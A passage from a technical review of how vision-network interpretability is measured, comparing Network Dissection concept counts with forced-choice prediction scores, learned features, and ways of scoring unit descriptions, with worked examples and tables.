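There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

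Some formulas showed that a unit had a broader meaning than its single label. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that added tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general, so it isn't really polysemantic.

A higher IoU is weak evidence on its own, because allowing longer formulas can only raise the best available score. Better evidence is that ResNet-18 was more accurate on images that activated units with a higher IoU, and this correlation strengthened as the formulas grew longer, reaching a modest 0.31 at ten concepts.

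The formulas also depend on the search method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions. When concepts overlapped, beam search missed the best formula in 10% to 40% of cases.

A formula can match a unit closely whether it joins related concepts, such as "tennis court OR baseball field", or unrelated ones, such as "horse OR car wheel", so a close match doesn't show that the unit is interpretable. Mu and Andreas had to judge this by reading the formulas of 128 units. They found a meaningful combination in 69% and unrelated concepts in the rest. Compositional labels describe polysemantic units more fully than single concepts do, as do the versions that La Rosa and colleagues fitted to separate activation ranges, but a person still has to decide which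 descriptions make sense.

### Matching a query to either meaning

In a forced-choice test, a participant who sees five cats and four cars among the strong references can match a query image to either.

Rare meanings don't lower the score much either. Suppose 90% of a unit's top-activating images show cats and 10% show cars. If the nine references are drawn at random from these images, there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of them shows a car. Only 10% of queries show cars, so participants see a car query without a car reference in about 4% of trials, and they may solve some of those by elimination.

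This leniency is reasonable under the definition of activation predictability, because someone who knows that a unit responds to cats and cars can predict its activations. But the test only covers predicting activations from images. Researchers who use units to follow a network's processing usually need to do the reverse, and infer from an active unit what the network has detected. When a polysemantic unit like this one is active, they can't tell whether the network detected a cat or a car.

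### Averages and maximums

Automated tests differ in how they combine a query's similarities to the references. Suppose images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and all others 0.2. For a unit with one meaning, the average similarity between the strongly activating query and the nine strong references is 0.8. If the references split five to four and the query belongs to the larger group, the average is

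(5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.53

The maximum is 0.8 for both units, because the query needs only one good match.

The MIS of Zimmermann and colleagues uses the average, so a second meaning lowers a unit's score. The table shows the probabilities if the margin is again divided by 0.16 and elimination does not help.

| Strong references | Average similarity | MIS probability | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
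| All of one kind | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Five and four, query from the larger group | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Five and four, query from the smaller group | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Three of each of three kinds | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Nine different kinds | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Even with nine kinds, the right query is more similar to the strong references than the wrong one is. A program that counted correct choices would give every unit in the table a perfect score. The MIS falls because it measures how clear the choice is. With these invented similarities, a second meaning lowers the score by about 0.11, roughly the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among the 835 networks.

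Klindt and colleagues' automated test takes the maximum and compares the queries with the strong references only. This rules out elimination but makes the test very tolerant of polysemantic units. They noticed that scores were often at the ceiling, and preferred an *interpretability index* based on the similarity between a unit's five top-activating images. If three images show cats and two show cars, four of the ten pairs match and six don't, so the average similarity is 0.44 instead of 0.8. The index is therefore stricter than either forced-choice score.

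It is unclear whether the average or the maximum comes closer to what people do. The MIS matches human answers more closely, but it also uses a newer similarity model, which could explain the difference.

### Mixing the units at random

Some researchers had claimed that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim with their rotation experiment, which removed 80% of the unique detectors in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the layer's 256 activations, *f*(*x*), by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which turns the axes without stretching the space. Each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones, with positive and negative weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude.

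The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose *Q*ᵀ undoes it. If *g* is the rest of the network, one can define *g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*), and then

*g*′(*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

The new network therefore produces exactly the same outputs as the old one, no matter how few detectors its rotated layer has. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors.

This is strong evidence against the idea that any direction in the layer would match concepts equally well. It also means that a detector count measures how a layer arranges its information, not how much information it contains. Two networks could perform equally well and contain the same features, yet have very different counts because one spreads its features over many units.

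Nobody seems to have published a forced-choice test of randomly rotated units, with people or with an automated score. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the MIS can score any direction, but they tried only single units and sparse autoencoder features. Klindt and colleagues compared units with directions that algorithms had chosen for a purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' work, a random mixture looked like a head detector in its top images. This suggests that rotation might lower prediction scores less than detector counts, because forced-choice tests rely on those top images, while Network Dissection also checks the unit against the rest of the dataset.

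### Directions that are easier to read than units

Units are more interpretable than random directions, but other directions may be more interpretable still. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than its units. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so switching to them is also a rotation. Apparently, a rotation fitted to the data can make a layer more interpretable, even though a random one makes it less so.

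Klindt and colleagues found clustered directions easier to predict than single units. Each of these directions is the centre of a group of images with similar activations. The clustered directions also scored higher on the interpretability index than single units and than directions from four other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. However, the method has a built-in advantage on this index, because it groups images by similar activations and the index gives higher scores to directions whose top images look alike.

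Klindt and colleagues also added units together in pairs. Most sums were harder to interpret than the better unit of the pair, but many were easier. Superposition would produce this result. For example, if one unit responds to dogs and cars and another to dogs and flowers, their sum is highest for dogs. But the clustered directions were clearer than single units even in untrained networks, so at least some of their advantage must come from the images and the architecture rather than from learned features that share units.

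The best evidence with human participants comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed answers from the 392 who completed them successfully. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations. This method approximates the layer's response to each photograph as a sum of recurring patterns, here ten, with no negative weights. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs as the learned feature. Participants took the forced-choice test on either the original units or these learned features.

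| Experiment | Network | Weak references | Accuracy, units | Accuracy, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | Least activating photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If the strong references all show monkeys and the weak ones don't, participants can sort the queries by animal without noticing the pattern that activates the unit. To prevent this, the researchers matched the references in the last two experiments, choosing weak ones from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strong ones. They acknowledge that this only partly solved the problem. With matching, the advantage of learned features on ResNet-50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points.

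Learned features were also at least as important as units to the networks' decisions, so their clarity did not come from choosing trivial patterns. But only one learned feature replaced each unit. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the feature may capture only the cats, which makes it easier to recognise but leaves the unit's response to cars unexplained.

### How learned features change the comparison

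Replacing units with learned features changed which network looked more interpretable. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored almost the same with single units, at 76.2% and 77.1%, but ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with learned features, at 85.1% compared with 81.5%. Colin and colleagues contrast this with the average MIS, which is higher for VGG-16 (0.893) than for ResNet-50 (0.874).

Their explanation is that ResNet-50 has more superposition, so single units make it look worse than it is. To test this, they measured how far each learned feature was concentrated on one unit. For a feature with weights *d* in a layer of *p* units, the score is

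alignment = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁ / ‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1)

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖*d*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A feature that uses a single unit scores 1, and one spread evenly over the whole layer scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, these are the scores of features spread evenly over 100 and about 86 units respectively. The difference is statistically significant but small, and features can be spread over many units without superposition if they are merely rotated away from the axes.

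ResNet-50's lead is also less certain than the researchers' margins of error suggest, because those margins reflect differences between participants but not the choice of features. If scores vary between features by 15 points, as they did between units in the pilot for the nine-network study, the difference between two averages over 80 features has a standard error of 2.4 points. A lead of 3.6 points could then be due to the choice of features.

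If the lead is real, ResNet ranks above VGG on learned features, as it did when Bau and colleagues counted detectors. But superposition alone cannot explain why detector counts and the MIS disagree, because both score single units and superposition should lower both. It could explain the disagreement only if Network Dissection penalized units with several meanings less than the MIS does. This is possible, since a ResNet unit with one strong meaning and several weaker ones could keep its label while the mixture of images among its references lowered its MIS. Nobody appears to have checked whether ResNet's units are like this.

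GoogLeNet's lead on the MIS may also depend on using single units. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50. GoogLeNet's units had an average MIS of 0.912, and its learned features scored about the same. ResNet-50's units averaged only 0.854, but its learned features reached 0.922, about level with GoogLeNet's. If other layers behave the same way, GoogLeNet ranks first because its features line up better with its units, not because the features are easier to understand.

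## Recognisable features that no dataset labels

Network Dissection can fail to count a unit as interpretable even when the unit responds to only one thing, because the Broden dataset may have no label for that thing. Bau and colleagues warned that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set" and planned to add more kinds of concept. People could still predict such a unit's activations perfectly in a forced-choice test, so label matching underrates networks with many of these units in a way that prediction tests don't.

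### How often the program's labels fit

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check the program's labels, and the results revealed gaps in Broden's vocabulary. They started with short phrases that people had written for the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. A unit counted as interpretable if crowd workers agreed that its phrase fitted. Zhou and colleagues add that workers then judged the human phrases and the program's labels in random order, without knowing which was which.

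| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases that workers accepted | Program's labels that workers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Across all 882 interpretable units, workers accepted 83% of the human phrases and 58% of the program's labels. The gap was 45 points in the first layer and between 20 and 29 points in the others. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures match only a minority of first-layer units well. The comparison somewhat favours the human phrases, since each had already passed one round of approval, but this was true in every layer and so doesn't explain the wider gap in the first.

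Workers accepted only 44% of the program's labels for colour units in the first layer, compared with 92% of the human phrases, even though every pixel in Broden has a colour name. These units may respond to contrasts between colours. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first layer of every vision network the researchers had examined consists mostly of units for colour contrasts and units for edges at a particular angle. Colour and texture labels don't describe units that respond to a boundary between blue and yellow or to a single edge.

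The detector count leaves out even more units, because a unit counts as a detector only if its label's IoU exceeds 0.04. One MIT CSAIL list has 101 detectors among the 384 units of a third layer, and another has 102 among the 256 units of a fifth layer. Both lists seem to describe a similar AlexNet at some stage of its training, so the comparison is rough. If the same numbers held for the network in the human check, at least 146 of the 247 interpretable units in its third layer and 92 of the 194 in its fifth would not count as detectors.

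Label matching therefore makes early layers look less interpretable than people find them, and it probably does the same to any network that relies heavily on shapes. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that shape matters even in the last convolutional layer. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes, and 117 of that layer's units then matched a different concept. The old and new concepts had a similar shape for 47 units, a similar texture for 31 and a similar colour for 18, and were similar types of object for 13. Shape was the most common link, but it is not one of Broden's six categories.

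Gaps in the vocabulary may also distort comparisons between training datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that Broden lacks many of the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks detect, and think its labels are better suited to networks trained on Places. If so, these gaps may explain some of the extra detectors that Bau and colleagues found in networks trained on Places. It is less clear that they could explain why ResNet ranks ahead of GoogLeNet, because GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer would need to have more recognisable but unlabelled features than ResNet's, and nobody seems to have checked this.

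### Curve units and Broden's vocabulary

People understand GoogLeNet's curve units well, but Broden's categories don't fit them. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and measured how the units responded. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for dataset images, and changing the colour made little difference. Sharp corners activated the units less than curves did, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners off. Someone who knew this pattern could therefore predict much of a unit's response to drawings unlike anything in the dataset. The predictions would not be perfect, because some barely visible changes to a curve altered the activation by several standard deviations.

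Broden's closest labels to shapes are its 47 textures, which come from the Describable Textures Dataset. That dataset labels each image with one or more English adjectives (Cimpoi, 2014). The copy on Hugging Face includes "lined", "spiralled" and "swirly" but no word for a single curve or edge. The compilers chose the words first and then searched for matching images, so a pattern without a common adjective was unlikely to be included. Even "swirly" would match a curve unit poorly, because Broden applies texture labels to whole images and doesn't mark where the curves are.

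When the right label is missing, Network Dissection still returns the best match among the available labels. *An Overview of Early Vision* describes many units in one early GoogLeNet layer that appear to detect curves, divots or boundaries, but Network Dissection matches them weakly to something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit matches "cat" best but seems to detect whiskers pointing left. If a wrong match exceeds the cut-off, the unit counts as a detector, so missing labels can raise a network's score as well as lower it.

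Top-activating images can mislead people in the same way. One curve unit responds strongly to a bare arc, which a clock detector should not do. But many of the images that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could label it "clock". Researchers can use artificial images, such as the arc, to settle some of the disputes Räz raised about which description fits a unit.

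Finding better features doesn't supply the missing labels either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in GoogLeNet that fill gaps left by the single units. Broden would lack labels for these too. Researchers could correct this particular omission quite easily, because a program can draw curves at any orientation and record exactly where they are.

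### Wrong matches and features without names

Adding labels would help with curves, but not with every recognisable unit, because the program sometimes assigns a different label even when a suitable one exists. People described one unit in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer as detecting windows, while the program matched it to "chequered". They described another as "horizontal lines", and the program matched it to "crosswalk". This is the ambiguity that Räz described, since rows of windows often look chequered and many crosswalks have parallel stripes. A longer list could make such mistakes more common by adding more labels that almost fit.

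Other features have no short name. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows that high-low frequency units respond to changes in detail at object boundaries and also where no object ends, so "object boundary" is too narrow a label and an accurate description needs a whole phrase. *An Overview of Early Vision* mentions several units that are even harder to describe, which seem to be early steps toward detecting animal body parts but still respond to many other things. A person might learn to predict their activations from examples without ever finding a description much shorter than a list of what they respond to.

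It can be hard to tell whether a feature has no name or has one that nobody has found yet. One later GoogLeNet unit looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues then noticed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They think "tilted circle detector" describes it better, and they cite it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

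### Naming units without Broden

Newer methods replace Broden's labels with longer word lists or free text. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP to match a unit's activations to words. Its code comes with lists of roughly 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 common English words, and users can substitute their own. Users can easily add a missing word because nobody has to outline examples of it in thousands of images, but someone still has to think of the word.

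Several later methods also depend on a list of concepts. *Discover-then-Name*, by Rao and colleagues (2024), names each sparse autoencoder feature with the closest text from a chosen set of concepts. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) adapts CLIP-Dissect to breast scans with a list of mammography concepts.

Other methods write their own descriptions. MILAN, from 2022, trains a small network to describe a unit's top-activating images. Describe-and-Dissect does the same with existing language models. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images before describing the unit. In principle, any of them could produce a phrase such as "fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other".

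Oikarinen and colleagues compared these methods on late layers of two ImageNet networks. They used SigLIP to estimate whether each image matched a unit's description, then correlated the estimates with the unit's activations. Each description in this table is a single concept or a single piece of text.

| Method | Source of the words | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Free text | 0.092 | 0.019 |
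| Network Dissection | Labelled concepts | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MAIA | Free text | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free text | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| CLIP-Dissect | List | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations | List | 0.241 | 0.297 |

The methods that could write any description did worse than the two that chose from a list, and MILAN did worse than Network Dissection. Linear Explanations may have had an advantage, because this version also used SigLIP to find its concepts, but it came first again when crowd workers judged which images showed what was described. Letting a method write any description is evidently not enough to make the description accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the worse results partly to inconsistency, since the methods based on language models described some units very well and others badly.

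We can learn little about curves from these results, because the comparison covers only late layers, where most features probably have ordinary names. The researchers think Network Dissection might do better on lower layers or on networks trained on Places. Methods that rely on CLIP might also struggle with shapes, because people rarely mention a curve's orientation in captions.

Wu, Timm and Maji found in *Describing Textures using Natural Language* that people used fewer different words and phrases for dots and lines than for spiralled or interlaced textures. A program could therefore describe a spiral correctly and still share few words with a person's description.

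### Pointing to a feature and describing it

If people could often predict a feature's activations without being able to describe the feature, the two definitions would disagree however many labels were added. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* provides some evidence on whether this happens. Its participants either pointed to where a feature was active or described it in their own words. The researchers expected the two tasks to measure different things, since a feature "can fire in a predictable location yet defy verbal description". But across the six networks, pointing accuracy correlated at just over 0.8 with both measures of description quality.

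This suggests that the two definitions disagree more because the vocabulary is fixed than because features must be named. When people can use their own words, the networks whose features they can locate also tend to be the ones whose features they can describe. The human check of AlexNet gives weaker support. Workers accepted at least 76% of the human phrases in every layer, but the check left out every unit without an acceptable phrase. These units made up about half of the second layer, and some may have been predictable but hard to put into words.

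Six networks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the higher of the two figures, 0.84, runs from about 0.1 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect or almost absent. The correlation is also calculated from averages for whole networks, so it doesn't show that the features people locate well are the ones they describe well. The paper includes examples of features that people could locate but not describe, and of the reverse.

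Concentrated activation might also explain the correlation, because it went with both better descriptions and better pointing. Its correlation with how well the descriptions fitted the images was 0.99. A small active area may show people both what to describe and where to click. The researchers also chose features that helped to classify photographs, so many probably represented objects or parts of objects, which are easier to name than the shapes in early layers.

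### What a name adds

Bau and colleagues had a good reason for wanting labels. They point out that visualisation methods reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". A forced-choice test has a similar limit, because it doesn't record what people recognised, so the next researcher has to work that out again from the photographs.

A name lets people share what they have learned about a feature and search for it. Cimpoi suggests using texture adjectives to explore large image collections, such as wallpaper or bedding catalogues, and a researcher could search a network's units in the same way. *An Overview of Early Vision* sorts GoogLeNet's early units into named families partly to help the researchers communicate. A name also makes a claim about a unit easier to test. For example, someone who says a unit detects clocks has to explain why it responds to a bare arc.

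A predictable pattern may be less useful without a name, especially to people outside the field. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* uses medical concepts to bring its results closer to how radiologists reason. A radiologist could compare a named concept with what is known about breast cancer, which would be much harder with only a sense of which scans activate a unit.

A feature can be recognisable before it has a name. Researchers studying GoogLeNet recognised two such patterns, then borrowed the word "evolute" for units that respond to curves facing away from the centre and described high-low frequency units by the contrast they detect.

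## Counting concepts versus averaging over units

The two rankings would still partly conflict even if Broden had a label for every recognisable feature. Network Dissection counts the unique detectors in a layer, while the forced-choice studies average over all the units they test. Adding an unreadable unit leaves the count unchanged but lowers the average, so enlarging a network can raise its count while lowering its average.

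### A worked example

Suppose network A has 1,000 units and network B has 400. Some units each match a different concept label, and people predict their activations with an accuracy of 0.90. Others match no label but are still predictable, with an accuracy of 0.85. The rest are unreadable, with an accuracy of 0.60.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Units that match a label | 300 | 100 |
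| Predictable but unlabelled units | 0 | 300 |
| Unreadable units | 700 | 0 |
| Share of units that match a label | 30% | 25% |
| Average accuracy | 0.69 | 0.86 |

A has three times as many matching units as B, and a slightly higher share of its units match, but B's average accuracy is 17 points higher. The count leaves out both B's unlabelled units, which keep B's average high, and A's unreadable units, which lower A's average.

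Let *U* be A's share of unreadable units minus B's, and *P* be B's share of predictable but unlabelled units minus A's. Here *U* is 0.70 and *P* is 0.75. A then leads on the share of matching units by *P* − *U*, and B leads on average accuracy by 0.30*U* − 0.05*P*, where 0.30 and 0.05 are the accuracies lost when an unreadable or an unlabelled unit takes the place of a matching one. Both leads are positive, and the order reverses, when

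*P* / 6 < *U* < *P*

With other accuracies, the 1/6 becomes the loss for an unlabelled unit divided by the loss for an unreadable one. The condition can hold only if *P* is positive. So if a reversal remains after division by layer size, the network with the higher average must have a larger share of predictable units that no label fits.

This assumes that each kind of unit is equally predictable in both networks. It also leaves out units that match a label but are hard to predict. Such units would make reversals easier because they raise a count and lower an average.

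### Reversals that come from size alone

A raw count can reverse the order under much weaker conditions. In B, 25% of units match. A has 2.5 times as many units as B, so it has more matching units whenever more than 10% of its units match.

Suppose only 200 of A's units match a label and the other 800 are unreadable. A still has more matching units than B, 200 to 100, but its share is smaller, 20% against 25%, and its average accuracy is lower, 0.66 against 0.86. Dividing the counts by layer size removes the reversal between count and average accuracy. The reversal would occur even if B's 300 unlabelled units were unreadable, because B's average would then be 0.675, still just above A's.

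Duplicate detectors can also change the result. If A's original 300 matching units covered only 90 different concepts, B would have more unique detectors, 100 to 90, although A would still have more matching units. An average doesn't account for duplicates, so 50 units that all detect dogs can raise it as much as 50 that detect different things.

Duplicates are common in real networks, such as the ResNet with up to 37 airplane units. Classes with more detectors don't seem to have especially good ones. Zhou and colleagues compared object classes in ResNet-152 and report almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of detectors for a class and their average IoU.

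### The widths of the networks ranked in 2017

The layers that Bau and colleagues compared differ in width by a factor of eight. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161 to the ranking.

| Network | Units in the output of the last convolutional layer or block | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 4 |
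| AlexNet | 256 | 5 |

Size may well explain why ResNet-152 ranks above GoogLeNet. ResNet-152 has twice as many units, so dividing the count by layer size would put it below GoogLeNet if it had fewer than twice as many unique detectors.

VGG-16 matches more concepts than GoogLeNet with half as many units, so layer size cannot explain its higher rank. Its ratio of unique detectors to units is more than twice GoogLeNet's, and when Zhou and colleagues divided the counts by layer size, VGG came first of the five architectures. For this pair, dividing by layer size worsens the conflict with the MIS.

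Zhou and colleagues kept the raw count as their main measure, though they noted that it "might favor large networks". Dividing the count by the number of units has the opposite bias, favoring small networks, because the number of concepts is limited. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so at most 58% of ResNet-152's 2,048 units could each match a different concept, while all 512 of VGG-16's units could in principle.

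### What happens when a layer gets wider

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of layer width in AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, averaged each unit's activation map to a single number and connected these numbers to the output. After training on Places, the new network was only half a point less accurate than the original but had many more detectors and unique concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of concepts.

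In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of every earlier convolutional layer except the first. Many more unique detectors appeared in all the convolutional layers, and accuracy again barely changed. Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of width, because the researchers also changed how the last convolutional layer connects to the output.

They suggest that the plateau may reflect a limit on AlexNet's ability to separate concepts, or on how many concepts help to classify scenes. If the number of concepts were limited, the count would level off because more and more units would match concepts already counted. For example, if each matching unit picked one of 100 equally likely concepts at random, 100 matching units would cover about 63 concepts, 300 would cover 95 and 800 would cover nearly all of them. Dividing the count by layer size is misleading on a plateau, because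 the ratio falls as the layer grows even if no concepts are lost. If the count stayed the same between 768 and 2,048 units, the ratio would fall by 62%.

Width could also raise an average, because fewer features have to share a unit when a layer has more units. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes toy networks in which wider layers had fewer polysemantic units but required more computation. The evidence from real vision networks is weaker. In the MIS study, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into five groups by their width relative to other layers of the same type in the same network.

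| Type of layer | Pearson correlation of width with average MIS, five groups | Same correlation, individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.94 is high because averaging within groups hides most of the differences between layers. Across individual convolutional and linear layers, width accounts for only about 7% of the variation in MIS. Some of that may be due to depth, since later layers are often wider and tend to score higher. The researchers acknowledge this but still take the result as a hint that designers should add width rather than layers.

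Their analysis compares layers within a network, so it doesn't show that wider networks have higher averages. The best direct comparison is between ResNet-50 and its wider version, and its result depends on the difficulty of the test. The wide version has the lower average MIS on the standard test, but the higher one when the query images come from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations. (GoogLeNet stays ahead of the other eight networks from the human study on this harder test too.)

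Better evidence for an effect of width comes from a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated score for 100 random neurons per network. The score is based on whether a description of a neuron's strongest activations can identify new text that activates it, and guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.565 and a much wider one averaged 0.667. A sparse network as wide as the second transformer averaged 0.866, so sparsity improved the average about twice as much as width did.

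### Averages and the least readable units

The average MIS of the 835 networks runs only from about 0.80 to 0.91, although individual units range from near chance to 0.99. (Two entries in the paper's list of the best networks, 0.985 and 0.39, fall outside the range of averages and are presumably misprints.)

Most of the difference between networks comes from their worst units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the 95th percentile of unit scores was about 0.95 in nearly every network, while the lower end varied much more. They also ranked the networks by the 5th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of a network's units fall below. The nine networks from the human study came out in almost the same order as when ranked by average score, with GoogLeNet still first. GoogLeNet therefore seems to lead because it has fewer very bad units, not because its best units are clearer.

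If readable units average 0.90 and unreadable ones 0.55, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreadable units lowers a network's average by 0.035. A difference of about 31 points in that share would then produce the whole gap between the best and worst networks.

However, the clearest examples of a separate group of failures come from unusual architectures. The four networks with the most variable scores are three ResMLPs and a gMixer, which replace both convolution and attention with simpler layers. In networks with low or medium variability, the scores had a single peak with a longer tail of low scores. This makes it less certain that a separate group of failures explains the differences between ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* links the worst units to superposition, but the MIS study did not measure superposition.

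The average excludes some failures. Zimmermann and colleagues left out units whose activation is practically constant across ImageNet because they considered that such units have no behaviour to understand. They made up more than 1% of units in 89 networks and more than 5% in 22. If constant units were included with a score of 0.5, a network with an average of 0.90 and 5% constant units would drop to 0.88. Even 1% would lower the average by 0.004, as much as GoogLeNet's lead over the runner-up.

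GoogLeNet ranks first when MIS is averaged over units, but it would almost certainly lose that place if researchers counted predictable units instead. It has roughly 7,000 units, whereas the 835 networks average about 84,000. Suppose a unit counted as predictable if its MIS was above 0.90. Even if every unit in GoogLeNet met that threshold, a network of average size would overtake it if just over 8% of its own units did.

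The same ambiguity affects sparse autoencoders, because the researcher chooses how many features they have. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses the average over features as a score for a whole autoencoder, while noting that such scores were not designed for this. The reasoning is that an autoencoder with more single-concept features should have a higher average. This holds if "more" means a larger share of the features, but not if it means a larger number, because an autoencoder can gain many clear features and still have a lower average if its unclear features grow by a larger proportion.

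### Which layers enter the score

Which of two networks ranks higher can also depend on whether a study scores only the last layer (Network Dissection), weights every unit equally (the MIS) or weights every layer equally (the human study).

Suppose network C has an early layer of 100 units with an average score of 0.80 and a late layer of 900 units with an average score of 0.90. Network D has two layers of 500 units, each with an average score of 0.87.

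| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Every unit weighted equally | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Every layer weighted equally | 0.85 | 0.87 |

AlexNet shows how much the choice can matter. In the human check of its units, 76% of those in the fifth and last convolutional layer were interpretable, 12 points more than the 64% across all five layers (63% if each layer has equal weight). Counting interpretable units instead puts the fourth layer ahead of the fifth, because it has 50% more units, although a smaller share of them (67%) is interpretable.

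Depth seems to affect interpretability differently in different networks, so scoring only one layer could change how the networks rank. In the human study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial correlation between a layer's position and people's accuracy in most of the nine networks, but a strong one in both CLIP networks. They suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder. A ranking based on late layers would then make the CLIP networks look more interpretable than they are overall.

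Across the 835 networks, depth accounts for only about 14% of the variation in MIS between individual convolutional and linear layers, so any one layer's MIS can be far from the usual pattern of rising with depth and dropping in the late layers.

A study that tests only some of a network's units must also allow for sampling error. In a pilot on 80 units of DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units stabilized the network's average more than repeating trials on the same units. The averages of random 60-unit subsets had a standard deviation of only 0.006. This understates the sampling error for a whole network, because each subset contained three quarters of the 80 units, so the averages were bound to be similar. The results for smaller subsets imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 across individual units, so a sample of 60 units from thousands would give a standard error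 of about 0.013.

The number of unique concepts in a network is much harder to estimate from a sample than an average over units. A sample of 84 units can match at most 84 concepts, and the total for the network depends on how many of the untested units repeat a concept. Studies with human participants can test only a small part of a network, so they can estimate an average reasonably well but not a count comparable to Network Dissection's.

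## Scoring a description by the activations it predicts

One kind of test combines concept labels with activation prediction. Someone describes a unit in words, uses the description to predict how strongly new images will activate the unit, and compares the predictions with the real activations. Other researchers can read and dispute the description, as they can a label in Network Dissection, but it doesn't have to come from a fixed vocabulary. The description scores well only if it predicts the unit's activations.

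### A common framework

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that almost all existing ways of evaluating descriptions follow the same steps. The evaluator makes one list, *a*, of the unit's activation on each image, and another, *c*, of whether the described concept is present in each image. The score, *s*(*a*, *c*), measures how well the two lists match.

In Network Dissection, each entry stands for a pixel, *c* comes from Broden's labels and *s* is the IoU. When crowd workers judge whether a phrase fits a unit's top-activating images, *c* comes from their answers, but only for images that activate the unit strongly. The forced-choice test also fits the framework if a group of strongly activating images replaces the description.

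The choice of *s* can change which description looks best. Suppose a unit is active only for pets, and six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit's activations are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the description "dog" predicts (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Recall is the share of the activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.

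| Description | Images that show it | Of these, images that activate the unit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 6 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% | 33% |

(Recall and precision have swapped places since the discussion of the monarch unit. There the unit's activation predicted the label, whereas here the description predicts the activation.)

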